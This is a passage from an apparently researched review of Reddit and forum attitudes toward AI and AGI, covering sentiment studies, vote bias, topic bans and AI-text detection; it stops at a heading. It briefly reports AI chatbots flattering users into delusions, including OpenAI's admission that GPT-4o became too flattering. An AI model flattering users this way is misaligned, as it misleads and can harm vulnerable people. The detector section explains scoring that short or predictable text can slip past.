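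The researchers settled their disagreements and compared the final labels with those from GPT-3.5, which achieved an F1 score of 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. For negative comments, precision is the share of comments labelled negative that are negative, and recall is the share of negative comments that the model labels negative. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model with 70% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of 0.7.

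Random mistakes make forums look more alike than they are, so they probably didn't create the difference between r/Futurology and r/singularity. Systematic mistakes could have created it, for instance if one forum had more sarcastic comments and the model classified them by their literal meaning. The test on 200 comments can't rule that out, because a random sample of that size would include only about nine from r/Futurology.

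The study has much weaker evidence for another of its conclusions, that tech forums were more polarised than others. Qi and colleagues used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, such as words for positive or negative emotions, and reports them as a percentage of all words. Comments on the tech forums scored 0.056 percentage points higher for positive emotion and 0.102 points higher for negative emotion, or about one extra positive word in every 1,800 and one extra negative word in every 1,000.

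The difference in positive emotion could easily be chance. Its p-value is 0.046, but the researchers made six such comparisons and say they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. That would raise it to 0.28, well above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The difference in negative emotion remains significant after the correction, but greater negativity alone would not make the tech forums more polarised. Even if both differences were real, they could arise because each commenter used slightly more emotional language, not because the community had split into two camps.

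The comparison also depends on which forums count as "tech". Qi and colleagues classed r/Futurology as non-tech, although its description says it is partly for speculation about technology. The other two in that group were r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog that often covers AI. None of the three represents the general public well.

The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?* (2024) reports that people in non-tech subreddits tended to talk about AI as a positive force. However, r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, which supplied two thirds of the non-tech comments, both leaned negative.

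### Method, mind and morality

Labelling comments as positive or negative doesn't show what people disagree about. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the frames people use to make sense of AI. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, and 1.39 million tweets from verified Twitter accounts from 2018 to April 2023. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, with 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

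Their topic model grouped words instead of whole documents, placing words close together if people use them in similar contexts. One group from Twitter, which the researchers labelled "Existential Risk", included "take over", "destroy", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia". The grouping doesn't show whether people expect utopia or destruction, so the researchers relied on the interviews for that, and found three main debates in them.

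The debate about how to build AI is between people who expect abilities to emerge from more data and computing power and people who want experts to design systems that they understand. An interviewee called Eoin complained that the usual answer to a problem was "let's buy a bigger box, as opposed to really understanding it". Another, Darius, expected people to keep building larger systems whether or not that was a good idea. If scale is enough to reach AGI, the main obstacles are money and computer chips, but if it isn't, AGI may require a new idea.

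People also disagree about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, a disagreement the researchers call the debate about mind. Sergio regarded talk of AI coworkers as "more a marketing ploy" and said AI was still a tool to him. Raymond thought a chatbot with enough long-term memory deserved the status of an "early proto-entity". Someone who agrees with Sergio will probably find it hard to imagine a machine that resists being switched off.

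The moral debate is mostly about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Rebecca, one of the interviewees, was "very disappointed with the regulators" for falling behind. Richard considered the ethical questions settled and saw no reason to keep discussing them. Most interviewees emphasised either the moral benefits or the moral risks, and few weighed the two against each other. Sergio said he stopped listening when anyone used words like "catastrophic".

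A person's position in one debate doesn't determine their position in the others. Raymond, for instance, argued that an AI that is only a tool is dangerous because, without a mind of its own, it can't refuse an order from someone evil. This fear of misuse differs from fears about loss of control, which usually assume that the AI would have its own aims.

The interviews can't show how common each position is among the public or on Reddit. The researchers recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn events about AI. 77% of those who gave their details were men, and half lived in the United States. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and another might have sorted the disagreements differently. The newspaper articles and tweets cover more people, but journalists and verified users aren't typical of the public either.

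Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning about AI can have the opposite of its intended effect as people repeat it. People who hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may repeat only the first half, which may attract investors. The researchers cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI played a critical role in the decision to start the company. This one anecdote doesn't show how often warnings backfire, and the researchers didn't try to measure it.

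### What has changed since 2023

Reddit posts about OpenAI have become much more negative. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about particular AI companies and products, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI, between October 2022 and December 2025. Among posts that mentioned only OpenAI or its models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Most of this rise was matched by a fall in the share of neutral posts.

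Posts about Anthropic, by contrast, became more positive between late 2023 and late 2025. The negative share fell from 49% to 27%, and the positive share rose from 20% to 35%. If people had simply turned against AI, posts about both companies should have become more negative.

Across all companies, 38% of the posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. These figures probably exaggerate how emotional the posts were. When three people labelled 150 posts by hand, at least two of them agreed that 42 were negative and 26 positive, but the AI classifier labelled 51 negative and 34 positive. If it overcounted at the same rate in all the posts, the true shares would be around 31% negative and 16% positive. The sample of 150 wasn't random, so this correction is rough, but negative posts would still outnumber positive ones by about two to one.

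The subjects of the posts suggest that the negative ones came more from dissatisfied customers than from people who fear AI. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the share of negative posts was 10 percentage points higher in the 46 days after the release than in the 46 days before. Some users wrote that they had lost a companion, and others that the new model had disrupted their writing or programming. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the negative share of posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 percentage points, largely because demand was so high that the service kept failing. Complaints about these failures count as negative even though the people making them want more AI.

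*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) got a more favourable result by measuring trust in generative AI instead. The study classified 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31% expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. Trust stayed slightly ahead of distrust throughout the period, with small shifts when companies released new models.

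Nearly half of these posts came from r/ChatGPT, which also supplied much of the data for Rahimzadeh and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a person can trust a product and still complain about it. People who rely on ChatGPT every day have the most reason to be angry when it changes. The trust study also ended before GPT-5's release, so it does not cover the largest backlash against OpenAI.

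Even human readers found the question of trust hard. Five paid volunteers read each of 2,690 posts, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.42. The researchers dropped posts on which no three of the five agreed, along with others that failed quality checks, and tested their classifier on some of the rest. Its F1 score was 0.8, but this probably overstates how well it performs on the full collection, which includes the kind of ambiguous posts that the test left out.

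About 88% of the posts that expressed distrust raised unreliability, such as wrong or inconsistent answers, and only 16% raised malevolence, the idea that AI is harmful or intends harm. A post could raise both. This contrasts with the polls in which about a third of Americans see a large risk of extinction. But people mostly go to r/ChatGPT to discuss ChatGPT, and someone who has just received a wrong answer will write about that, whatever they believe about AI's long-term risks.

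Neither study measures opinion about AGI. Rahimzadeh and colleagues left out r/Futurology and r/singularity because they chose only forums about particular companies and products. Pessianzadeh and colleagues included both, but their keywords were mostly the names of models and companies, plus terms such as "LLM" and "generative AI". The list included "AI apocalypse" but neither "AGI" nor "AI" by itself, so a post about whether AGI will end paid work counted only if it also contained a keyword such as "ChatGPT".

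Narrower evidence suggests that jobs are still the subject people are most negative about. *what does reddit actually talk about when it discusses ai*, an analysis from the Effective Altruism Forum, divides Reddit posts about AI safety into 23 groups, the largest of which contains about 10% of the posts. The most negative groups were about immediate disruption, such as losing a job to AI, rather than abstract existential risk. This is consistent with the Rochester study, where the job automation topic also leaned negative, and with the experiment in which messages about jobs appealed to people more than messages about extinction.

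AI has also become a more common subject on forums that aren't about technology. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports that 0.43% of posts on r/teenagers matched a list of AI keywords in 2023–2025, compared with 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. AI posts rose by about two thirds, from 259 to 430 a month, but their share also grew because the total number of monthly posts fell by a third.

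Some forums have become more negative about AI, but at least one has become more open to it. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) covers an anonymous forum for economists, where discussion of AI became more negative each year after 2012. The tone began to improve in 2018, and from 2022 people were more open to AI than they had been at the start. This may be because economists see AI as a useful research tool or have less fear of losing their jobs.

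### Who writes the posts

Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of American adults under 30 said they used Reddit, compared with 31% of those aged 30 to 49, 11% of those aged 50 to 64 and 3% of those 65 and over. About 27% of men and 17% of women used it, as did 30% of college graduates and 14% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

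Pollsters can partly correct for such differences by weighting, but researchers who download Reddit posts usually know only the posters' usernames. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Young Americans are now more worried about AI than those aged 50 to 64, which would make Reddit more negative than the public. But heavy users of AI have a better opinion of it than other people do, and they are probably overrepresented on r/ChatGPT. The overall bias is likely to differ between forums.

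The people who discuss AI on Reddit have probably changed as well. *Tweeting AI* (2017) found that Reddit users were more optimistic about AI than Twitter users. It also examined the recent posts of 5,382 Reddit users who had written about AI, and on average a quarter of those posts were about training neural networks and intelligence. After ChatGPT, many people with no technical background joined in. If a forum becomes more negative over the years, its old members may have changed their minds, or less enthusiastic people may have arrived. Researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time to separate these explanations.

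Pessianzadeh and colleagues tried to identify what kind of person wrote each post. According to their classifier, software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while the general public expressed more distrust than trust. This resembles the gap between experts and the public in surveys, but the classifier relied only on the text. It may have labelled someone a software developer because their post praised AI's programming skills, which would create a link between developers and trust. Drexel University's summary of the study, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, says the results suggest that "the public remains largely divided" over AI. The researchers are more careful in their own paper, where they limit the findings to specific online communities.

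Text analysis of a forum captures only the people who write there, and most visitors never do. In 2006 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen proposed a rule of thumb that 90% of the people in an online community only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content, though the proportions vary between communities. Those who only read may hold the same views as those who write, but people with strong feelings have more reason to comment.

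A small number of users can write a large share of a forum's comments. In the Rochester sample, 249 people wrote the 1,227 comments from r/aiwars, where users argue about AI-generated art. At least 978 of these comments, or 80%, therefore came from someone who already had another comment in the sample. The corresponding share was 61% on r/singularity and 32% on r/Futurology. A small group of frequent commenters may therefore explain more of r/singularity's positive lean than of r/Futurology's negative lean. Qi and colleagues could have tested this by counting each author once instead of each comment.

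Researchers also lose many posts before the analysis begins. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 849,603 posts and excluded 21% because they had been deleted by users or removed. On a forum whose moderators restrict repetitive threads about AGI, the remaining posts would make the subject look less popular than it is.

Collecting posts but not comments matters even more for r/Futurology. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected 41,684 posts from the forum, but only 893 passed their filters. On r/technology, only 13 of 128,322 did. Users of both forums mostly submit links to news stories, and the researchers excluded posts without text. Users debate the stories in the comments, which the researchers did not collect. As a result, r/Futurology supplied only 0.4% of the posts, although it is one of the largest forums in the dataset by subscribers.

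Finally, AI may have written some of the text. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note this possibility in their data and say they could not reliably identify AI-written posts.

### How early votes affect later ones

A comment's score is a poor measure of what a forum's members think, partly because people follow the votes that others have already cast. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site where users could vote comments up or down, as on Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to get an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to add another and raised the final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers' votes offset them.

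Glenski and Weninger (2017) found a different pattern on Reddit itself in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. A random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not raise comment scores. A random downvote lowered post scores by 5% and comment scores by 37%. Most comments have low scores, so a 37% drop may be only a vote or two, but even that can change a comment's position on the page. Reddit's ranking may explain why readers didn't correct the downvotes, since few readers see a comment once it sinks to the bottom of a long thread.

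These experiments predate ChatGPT, and neither was about AI in particular. If the same thing happens in threads about AGI, the first few readers disproportionately influence which opinions appear popular. Suppose half of a forum's members like a hopeful comment about AGI and half dislike it. If the first person to vote dislikes it, the comment may end up near the bottom with a negative score, and a visitor could conclude that the whole forum is hostile to the idea.

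Qi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting every comment equally, whatever its score. But votes can also affect what people write. Someone whose hopeful comments keep getting downvoted may stop posting them, so their opinion would be missing from the text researchers collect.

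## Hostility to AGI discussion on r/Futurology and other forums

Some of the hostility that AI enthusiasts meet on Reddit reflects public opinion, and even a forum that mirrored the public exactly would feel hostile to someone who likes AI. In late 2025, a programmer told a Reddit programming forum that AI had made them more productive. The reaction was so negative that they asked users of another site why Reddit was so anti-AI. One reply suggested that most of society was against AI and that the site where they were asking was the exception. Polls support that reply, at least for Americans.

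The programmer's critics objected to a favourable view of AI. Other people are tired of the subject and want fewer threads about AGI, whether hopeful or gloomy. Readers may also reject a post because they think a language model wrote it, even if they agree with its claims.

Individual threads can show what people argue, but not how common each view is. People are also more likely to quote heated threads elsewhere than dull ones.

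### What people argue about

The same few positions recur in arguments about AGI, and some of them contradict each other.

Many commenters regard AGI as a sales pitch. On a small Reddit-like forum, one user wrote that current technology had no chance of reaching AGI, and that anyone who thought otherwise was either ignorant or selling snake oil. AI companies do profit from the idea. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, partly to fund work on AGI, and OpenAI later raised money for the same purpose at a $300 billion valuation.

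But a prediction can be true even if a company has a financial reason to make it. Some of the exaggeration also comes from outside the companies. Around January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen speculated that OpenAI might have "broken out" and built AI that could improve itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own staff tried to calm such talk. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, complained of "vague AI hype" on social media and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

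Other sceptics accept that the companies are sincere but think they are building the wrong kind of machine. *I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (mooreds, 2025), a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to an essay of the same name and drew 442 comments. The user Animats picked out the essay's objection that language models don't get better with practice. A new employee improves by hearing what they did wrong, but a language model keeps the abilities it came with. Animats contrasted this with the self-driving car company Waymo, which simulates many variations of every near-miss.

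Progress since then has disproved some versions of this argument, including the claim that AI could never produce a new idea. The Hive Index lists an r/singularity thread titled "AI Closes in on the Riemann Hypothesis", and in November 2026 AI helped prove that hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a model can prove a theorem without learning anything lasting from the work, so the proof doesn't answer Animats's objection.

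Another common position is that AGI may well work but would benefit its owners. In spring 2026, r/singularity users discussed Sam Altman's views on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* quotes a commenter who wrote that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and wanted broad collective ownership of companies instead. In response to a claim that AGI would create tremendous wealth, a user on another forum asked whether the AI would dig the cobalt itself or send children to mine it.

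People who see AGI as a danger often argue with those who think it is impossible. When the user above wrote that current technology had no chance of leading to AGI, someone replied that the dangers were worth discussing whether or not language models lead to it. They added that people had worried about AGI long before language models existed, and that people would need a solution before AGI arrived because afterwards it would be too late.

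AGI came up on r/Futurology in December 2025, in a thread about a Chinese rule that chatbots must pass a 2,000-question ideological test. According to *r/futurology · Saturday, December 27, 2025* (2025), a machine-written digest of that day's threads, commenters wondered how a future AGI would react to such programming and suggested that it might start to think for itself. The digest doesn't make clear whether they feared or hoped for this. Either is possible, since an AI that ignores its makers is the classic loss-of-control scenario but would also be a poor tool for propaganda.

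Some people want AGI sooner. One commenter argued that delaying it would cause millions of deaths by slowing medical progress. A Reddit user with too many photographs to sort kept buying hard drives, believing AGI would one day organise the photographs.

Whether people fear AGI or want it soon may depend on how easy they think it would be to switch off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8. The same disagreement appears in forum threads, though forum users may reason differently from experts.

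People who think AGI is impossible and people who expect it to take their jobs may both downvote an enthusiastic post about AGI.

### From downvotes to bans

Downvoting is the easiest way to show hostility. Ridicule is easier to document because it can be quoted, though the person quoting it chooses the examples. People other than enthusiasts are also ridiculed. During an r/singularity argument about machine consciousness in spring 2026, a commenter pointed out that a DeepMind researcher had spent more than 20 years in the field, then added sarcastically that "our redditors know it better".

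Much of the conflict happens on forums that have little to do with AGI. On the forum for Godot, a free program for making video games, a user wrote in a post titled *Has anyone else noticed that any topic related to AI* that engagement and conflict "SKYROCKET" whenever anyone mentioned AI. A recent thread about whether AI was a financial bubble had 60 replies and 500 views. The only thread the user had seen a moderator close by hand was about AI. A busy thread doesn't show that a forum welcomes the topic, because people may also reply to threads about subjects they dislike.

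Users can sometimes hide a discussion without a moderator. In another Godot thread, *We seriously need to ban all discussions about AI on this forum*, someone asked for "backup" and urged others to flag the topic, noting that enough flags would hide it automatically. It isn't clear whether they wanted to hide a discussion of AI or the demand to ban such discussions.

Removals and bans are hard for outsiders to document. r/Futurology links to a page about its moderation procedures, but readers don't see the removed posts. If someone claims that moderators removed a post because it was optimistic about AGI, the claim may be true, but the post could also have been a duplicate or too short. Outsiders often learn of a ban only when a moderator or the banned user mentions it. Rules that limit a topic are much easier to document, because moderators have to publish them for people to follow them.

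### Limits on AI as a topic

The moderators of r/programming, which has 6.9 million members, announced a trial ban on content about large language models in April 2026. The trial was to last two to four weeks, after which the moderators would consider making the ban permanent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. It covered news about new models, guides to building or modifying one, and questions from developers about whether AI would replace them. Technical posts about other kinds of machine learning were still allowed. The forum had already banned text written by language models, and the new rule extended the ban to posts about them written by people.

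Tom's Hardware describes the ban as an attempt to stop one fashionable subject from crowding out the rest. One defender of the ban compared it to what happened on a basketball forum. After the star Caitlin Clark turned professional, posts about her took up about 80% of the front page on some days, and the moderators eventually banned "low effort" ones. The forum's members presumably wanted to read about other players too, rather than disliking Clark.

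A critic of the ban objected that Reddit's voting system already deals with boring posts. If members weren't interested in language models, they would vote the posts down, so posts that reached the front page must have been popular. That is a good argument against moderators who claim to know what members want. But members vote on posts one at a time, so they might like each of 20 posts about AI and still dislike a front page with nothing else on it.

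The volume of writing about AI can also overwhelm people who don't object to the subject. SocArXiv, an online archive where social scientists share papers, paused new submissions about AI in November 2025. For about three months it accepted some empirical research on AI in society but turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, which would have included even careful papers about AGI. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease pressure on the moderators, encourage authors to find other outlets and allow time to write a policy.

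On 24 October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for programs whose code anyone can use and change, barred AI projects. The rule is about software more than opinions. Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, objects that the new rules also cover a project's age, its number of contributors, its existing audience and whether its creator speaks English. Someone who has maintained a useful program alone for years could therefore fail them. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, makes a similar complaint. The moderators promised to revisit the rules, but by 27 October they had not decided which exceptions to make.

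It is unclear whether r/Futurology limits posts about AI. None of the 13 rules it displayed in around early 2025 did, and Artificial Intelligence was one of its 15 post categories. The digest from 27 December 2025 lists seven posts, three of them about AI, so there was no complete ban then. But 27 December was a Saturday, so the forum could still have had a partial limit, such as allowing AI posts only at weekends.

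Two of those three posts were favourable to AI. One described an AI "accountability coach" that reads its user's journal and points out when they haven't done what they intended. In the other, a user asked whether AI could expose waste and bias in politics, schools and healthcare. According to the digest, commenters generally agreed that AI could find inefficiencies, but doubted that it would be objective when powerful people controlled it and its training data was biased. Some joked that it would just confirm how broken everything was. Software summaries may make an argument sound more polite than it was, but the thread is still an example of r/Futurology users discussing an optimistic idea on its merits.

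### r/accelerate and other forums that take sides

People who found r/Futurology and r/singularity too sceptical set up r/accelerate as a pro-AI alternative. The name refers to accelerationism, the view that technological progress should go faster. Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

Some pro-AI forums exclude critics as a matter of policy. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* reproduces the descriptions of several forums without their names. The description of one with 30,911 members, probably r/accelerate, begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" Another, with 125 members, allows no "decels or neutrals" and is described as an alternative to r/singularity, r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial.

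In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had also quietly banned more than 100 users who, in their view, had become deluded while talking to chatbots. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that these users thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. A moderator called language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). The Latin Times notes that OpenAI had itself admitted that its GPT-4o model had become too flattering.

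The moderators can't diagnose anyone from forum posts, and they may have banned some people who were merely eccentric. But the bans show that a forum can be enthusiastic about AGI without tolerating every claim about it. Outsiders can learn little about bans like these, since the moderators had removed more than 100 people before announcing it.

Opponents of AI have forums with similar rules. One community on another site welcomes people who think nothing can stop the AI companies, but bars "boosters", whom it defines as people who use AI heavily and see it as a source of good. Neither kind of forum is useful for judging how persuasive an argument is, because the people most likely to object to it aren't allowed to reply.

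### Why people react this way

Some founders of pro-AI forums blame newcomers for the hostility. The 125-member community says that the larger forums became "overpopulated". r/Futurology gained millions of members after 2014, but most of that growth came years before ChatGPT, and the study of similar forums found no lasting fall in comment scores. Growth may have made r/Futurology's members more like the general public, which is wary of AI. But it can't be the whole explanation, because posts on Futurology Today, r/Futurology's sister site with only 619 listed readers, were also pessimistic about jobs in 2025. The explanation is more plausible for r/singularity, since most of its members joined in 2023 and 2024.

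Fear for jobs is a better explanation of why good news about AGI annoys people. In May 2026 a post on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI courses, asked *Why do people hate AI?* and mentioned graduates booing speakers who brought up AI. The poster, who enjoyed being able to talk to an AI at any hour, suspected that people were worried about jobs and capitalism. Jobs are also a major source of negative feeling in the polls and the analyses of Reddit posts. But fear for jobs doesn't explain why people would want less discussion of AGI. Those who expect to lose their livelihoods have good reason to talk about it, and r/programming's ban covered their questions as well as enthusiasts' news.

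Distrust of AI companies could make people reject a claim about AGI because of who made it. On r/Futurology in December 2025, commenters largely agreed with the journalist Kara Swisher that the public was increasingly angry with technology billionaires, citing tax avoidance and private space races. People who share that anger may dismiss any prediction of AGI as advertising for billionaires, even if it comes from a university researcher. An experiment could test this by showing people the same prediction attributed to different sources.

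Fatigue with repeated posts is the best documented, because moderators give it as a reason for their rules. They now must also handle AI-written posts, a job Gilbert (2026) calls "as grueling as it is fraught" in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. r/Futurology's rule against general invitations to discuss familiar topics suggests its moderators were tired of some questions too. However, moderators see every submission, including the ones they remove, so they may tire of a subject long before ordinary readers do.

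Voting makes any dislike more visible, since early downvotes can push a comment out of sight. Depending on the forum, this can happen to AGI enthusiasts or sceptics. On a forum where many members take AGI seriously, a person who doubted that it was close told another user that they couldn't reply in the original thread "because of the downvoting".

Researchers could test these explanations against each other by comparing how hopeful and gloomy posts about the same news perform. If readers are just tired of AGI, both should do badly. If they fear for their jobs or distrust the companies, the gloomy posts should do much better. Researchers would need to collect the posts as they appear, before moderators remove any, and record the time of each, since posts at busy hours attract more votes. Fatigue alone can explain a ban like r/programming's, but not a forum's preference for bad news.

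### Whether the hostility is reasonable

The sceptics' first argument is that AGI is a vague concept. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes the term as a buzzword that spreads quickly and sets ambitious but vague goals. Some predictions are too extreme for readers to check. In 2005, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. Members of a forum for "evidence-based speculation" can fairly ask for evidence for such claims.

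Many experts were sceptical of AGI too. In the early 2025 survey of AI experts, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of the experts have probably changed their minds since the advances of 2026.

Even at the time, such figures didn't justify ignoring the subject. In a discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay addressed to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time), a commenter pointed out that most experts could still put the chance of the current approach leading to AGI at 10% or more, even though 76% thought it unlikely. "Unlikely" can describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in three, and people buy insurance against risks much smaller than one in ten.

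*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that discussion of the singularity is justified even if its probability is very low, because its impact would be so great. For example, a 1% chance of an event that kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The weakness of this argument is that it applies to any imaginable catastrophe that would do enough harm. It holds only if there is reason to think the probability isn't practically zero. Rapid progress in AI and warnings from the researchers who build it are both such reasons.

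Downvoting a post also differs from arguing with it, because a downvote can bury the post without giving its author a reason. Animats, by contrast, gave a reason for doubting that AGI was close, which other people could examine and answer. One writer on AI risk told readers who downvoted without comment that they were showing "discomfort, not logic". That may be true of some of them, but others probably thought the essay was bad and didn't want to explain why.

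A forum loses more by excluding discussion of AGI when AGI is central to its subject. Programmers who can't discuss language models on r/programming can go to a forum about language models, and r/programming will still be about programming. Excluding AGI is harder to justify on r/Futurology, because its subject is the future of humanity and technology. If people can't discuss AGI there, many of them will end up on forums like r/accelerate, where the moderators have already taken a side on AI.

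## How much forum text is written by AI

AI probably wrote about 1% of Reddit comments in mid-2024, excluding very short ones. Detection software flagged more than twice as many, but the estimate allows for false alarms. Newer evidence doesn't give a share for Reddit as a whole, and none of the studies here covers r/Futurology.

### How detectors work

Statistical detectors work because language models tend to pick more predictable words than people do. A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. The detector runs a text through its own language model and checks how probable each word was.

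Some subjects are more predictable than others, so the detector also needs something to compare the text with. An early method called DetectGPT altered the text slightly, many times over, and checked whether the original was more probable than the altered versions. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar result with far less computing. At each point in the text, it compares the actual word with the other words that the model could have put there:

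score = (log-probability of the actual words − average log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible next words. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the probability-weighted average is −1.03. The most likely word scores 0.34 above this average, and the least likely scores 0.58 below it. A single word is too little to judge by, but a writer who keeps choosing likely words over a few hundred words will get a high score. Short comments are therefore hard to judge. People who write predictably, including some non-native speakers, can also get high scores.

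The other main type of detector is a trained classifier, which learns to tell AI text from human text using labelled examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained one on 28.8 million AI-written and 13.6 million human samples. They produced some of the AI samples by having language models answer questions from Reddit or polish real comments, so the detector may also flag a comment that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up.

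Classifiers can fail on kinds of text they weren't trained on, so high accuracy on essays or news articles doesn't guarantee that a detector works on forum comments. When Sun and colleagues left social media samples out of the training data, the detector labelled only 63% of Reddit texts correctly, compared with 98.4% when the samples were included.

AI text detectors have improved since ChatGPT came out. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a 2023 test of 14 tools that found them neither accurate nor reliable, and a later working paper in which commercial tools did far better. Pangram, the company behind one of those commercial tools, advertises 99.98% accuracy. But if AI-written text is rare enough, most of the text that even an accurate detector flags will have been written by people.

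### Long comments in 51 subreddits

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran the AI-text detector Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments from January 2022 to December 2024. They picked 51 subreddits by hand from the 1,000 with the most subscribers and collected 38 million comments. Dropping comments shorter than 250 tokens, or about 180 words, left 9.0 million. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of AI authorship of 0.99 or higher.

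The table shows the highest share that any subreddit of each type reached in a single month.

| Type of subreddit | Highest monthly share | Month | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | Feb 2023 | 8.46 |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | Jul 2023 | 7.69 |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | Jul 2023 | 6.33 |
| Casual chat | r/funny | May 2023 | 3.13 |
| Discussion | r/politics | Sep 2023 | 1.28 |

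The average across all 51 subreddits was much lower, at under 1%. La Cava and colleagues don't report that figure, but it follows from others they do. Discussion subreddits supplied 16% of the long comments and 21% of the flagged ones, so their comments were flagged at about 1.3 times the average rate. No discussion subreddit's rate ever exceeded 1.28%, which puts the overall average below 1%.

The same numbers cast doubt on the study's conclusion that people use AI least on discussion forums because they want to express their own views there. Those forums had the lowest peak, but their overall rate was above average. Social support subreddits had half of the long comments but only 27% of the flagged ones.

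The r/teenagers peak may partly reflect false positives. The detector flagged some comments posted there before ChatGPT existed, and when the researchers read them, they found repetitive text with little punctuation. They suspect that older text generators wrote it. A simpler explanation is that teenagers sometimes paste the same phrase over and over, which makes the text very easy for a language model to predict.

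Dropping the short comments could bias the estimate in either direction. Chatbots tend to write at length, so AI text is probably more common among long comments than short ones. The researchers kept only 24% of the comments, and if people wrote all the rest, a 1% AI share among long comments would be 0.24% of all comments. But the study would miss any bot that posts only one-line replies.

The strict threshold lowers the estimate. Reducing it from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the number of flagged comments, although humans presumably wrote some of the extra ones. The 0.99 threshold also doesn't mean that 99% of the flagged comments were AI-written. The true share depends on how accurate the detector's probabilities are for Reddit comments, which the researchers couldn't test because they had no labelled ones.

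On average, no more than about 2% of users posted any flagged comments in a given month. After the first wave of interest in ChatGPT, the detector flagged around a fifth of what those users wrote, so most of them seem to be people who sometimes use a chatbot rather than accounts that post only AI text.

### Whether readers vote differently on AI text

Readers mostly gave flagged comments about the same scores as other comments. La Cava and colleagues made 102 comparisons, each within one subreddit and one month, and found a consistent difference in only 26. In 25 of those, the flagged comments scored higher.

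r/technology, the closest of the 51 subreddits to r/Futurology in subject, had higher scores for flagged comments in three months. The average effect size there was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. If you picked one flagged and one unflagged comment at random, the flagged one would have the higher score 27 percentage points more often than the lower one, for example 60% of the time against 33%, with ties making up the rest.

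This comparison is weak evidence that readers like AI text or can't recognise it. The flagged comments were longer, and readers may reward the effort that a long comment seems to show. The comparison also didn't account for the thread's topic or how well known the author was. If people wrote many of the flagged comments, the scores would resemble those of other human comments.

AI text did less well where it started a thread. When flagged and unflagged posts had clearly different scores, the flagged posts more often scored lower, as on r/CryptoCurrency and r/writing. They scored higher on r/AITAH, where people ask whether they behaved badly. Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles on the blogging site Medium averaged 69 likes, while others averaged 128. The gap was about as large among authors with similar follower counts, so popular writers avoiding AI doesn't fully explain it.

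### Removing the false alarms

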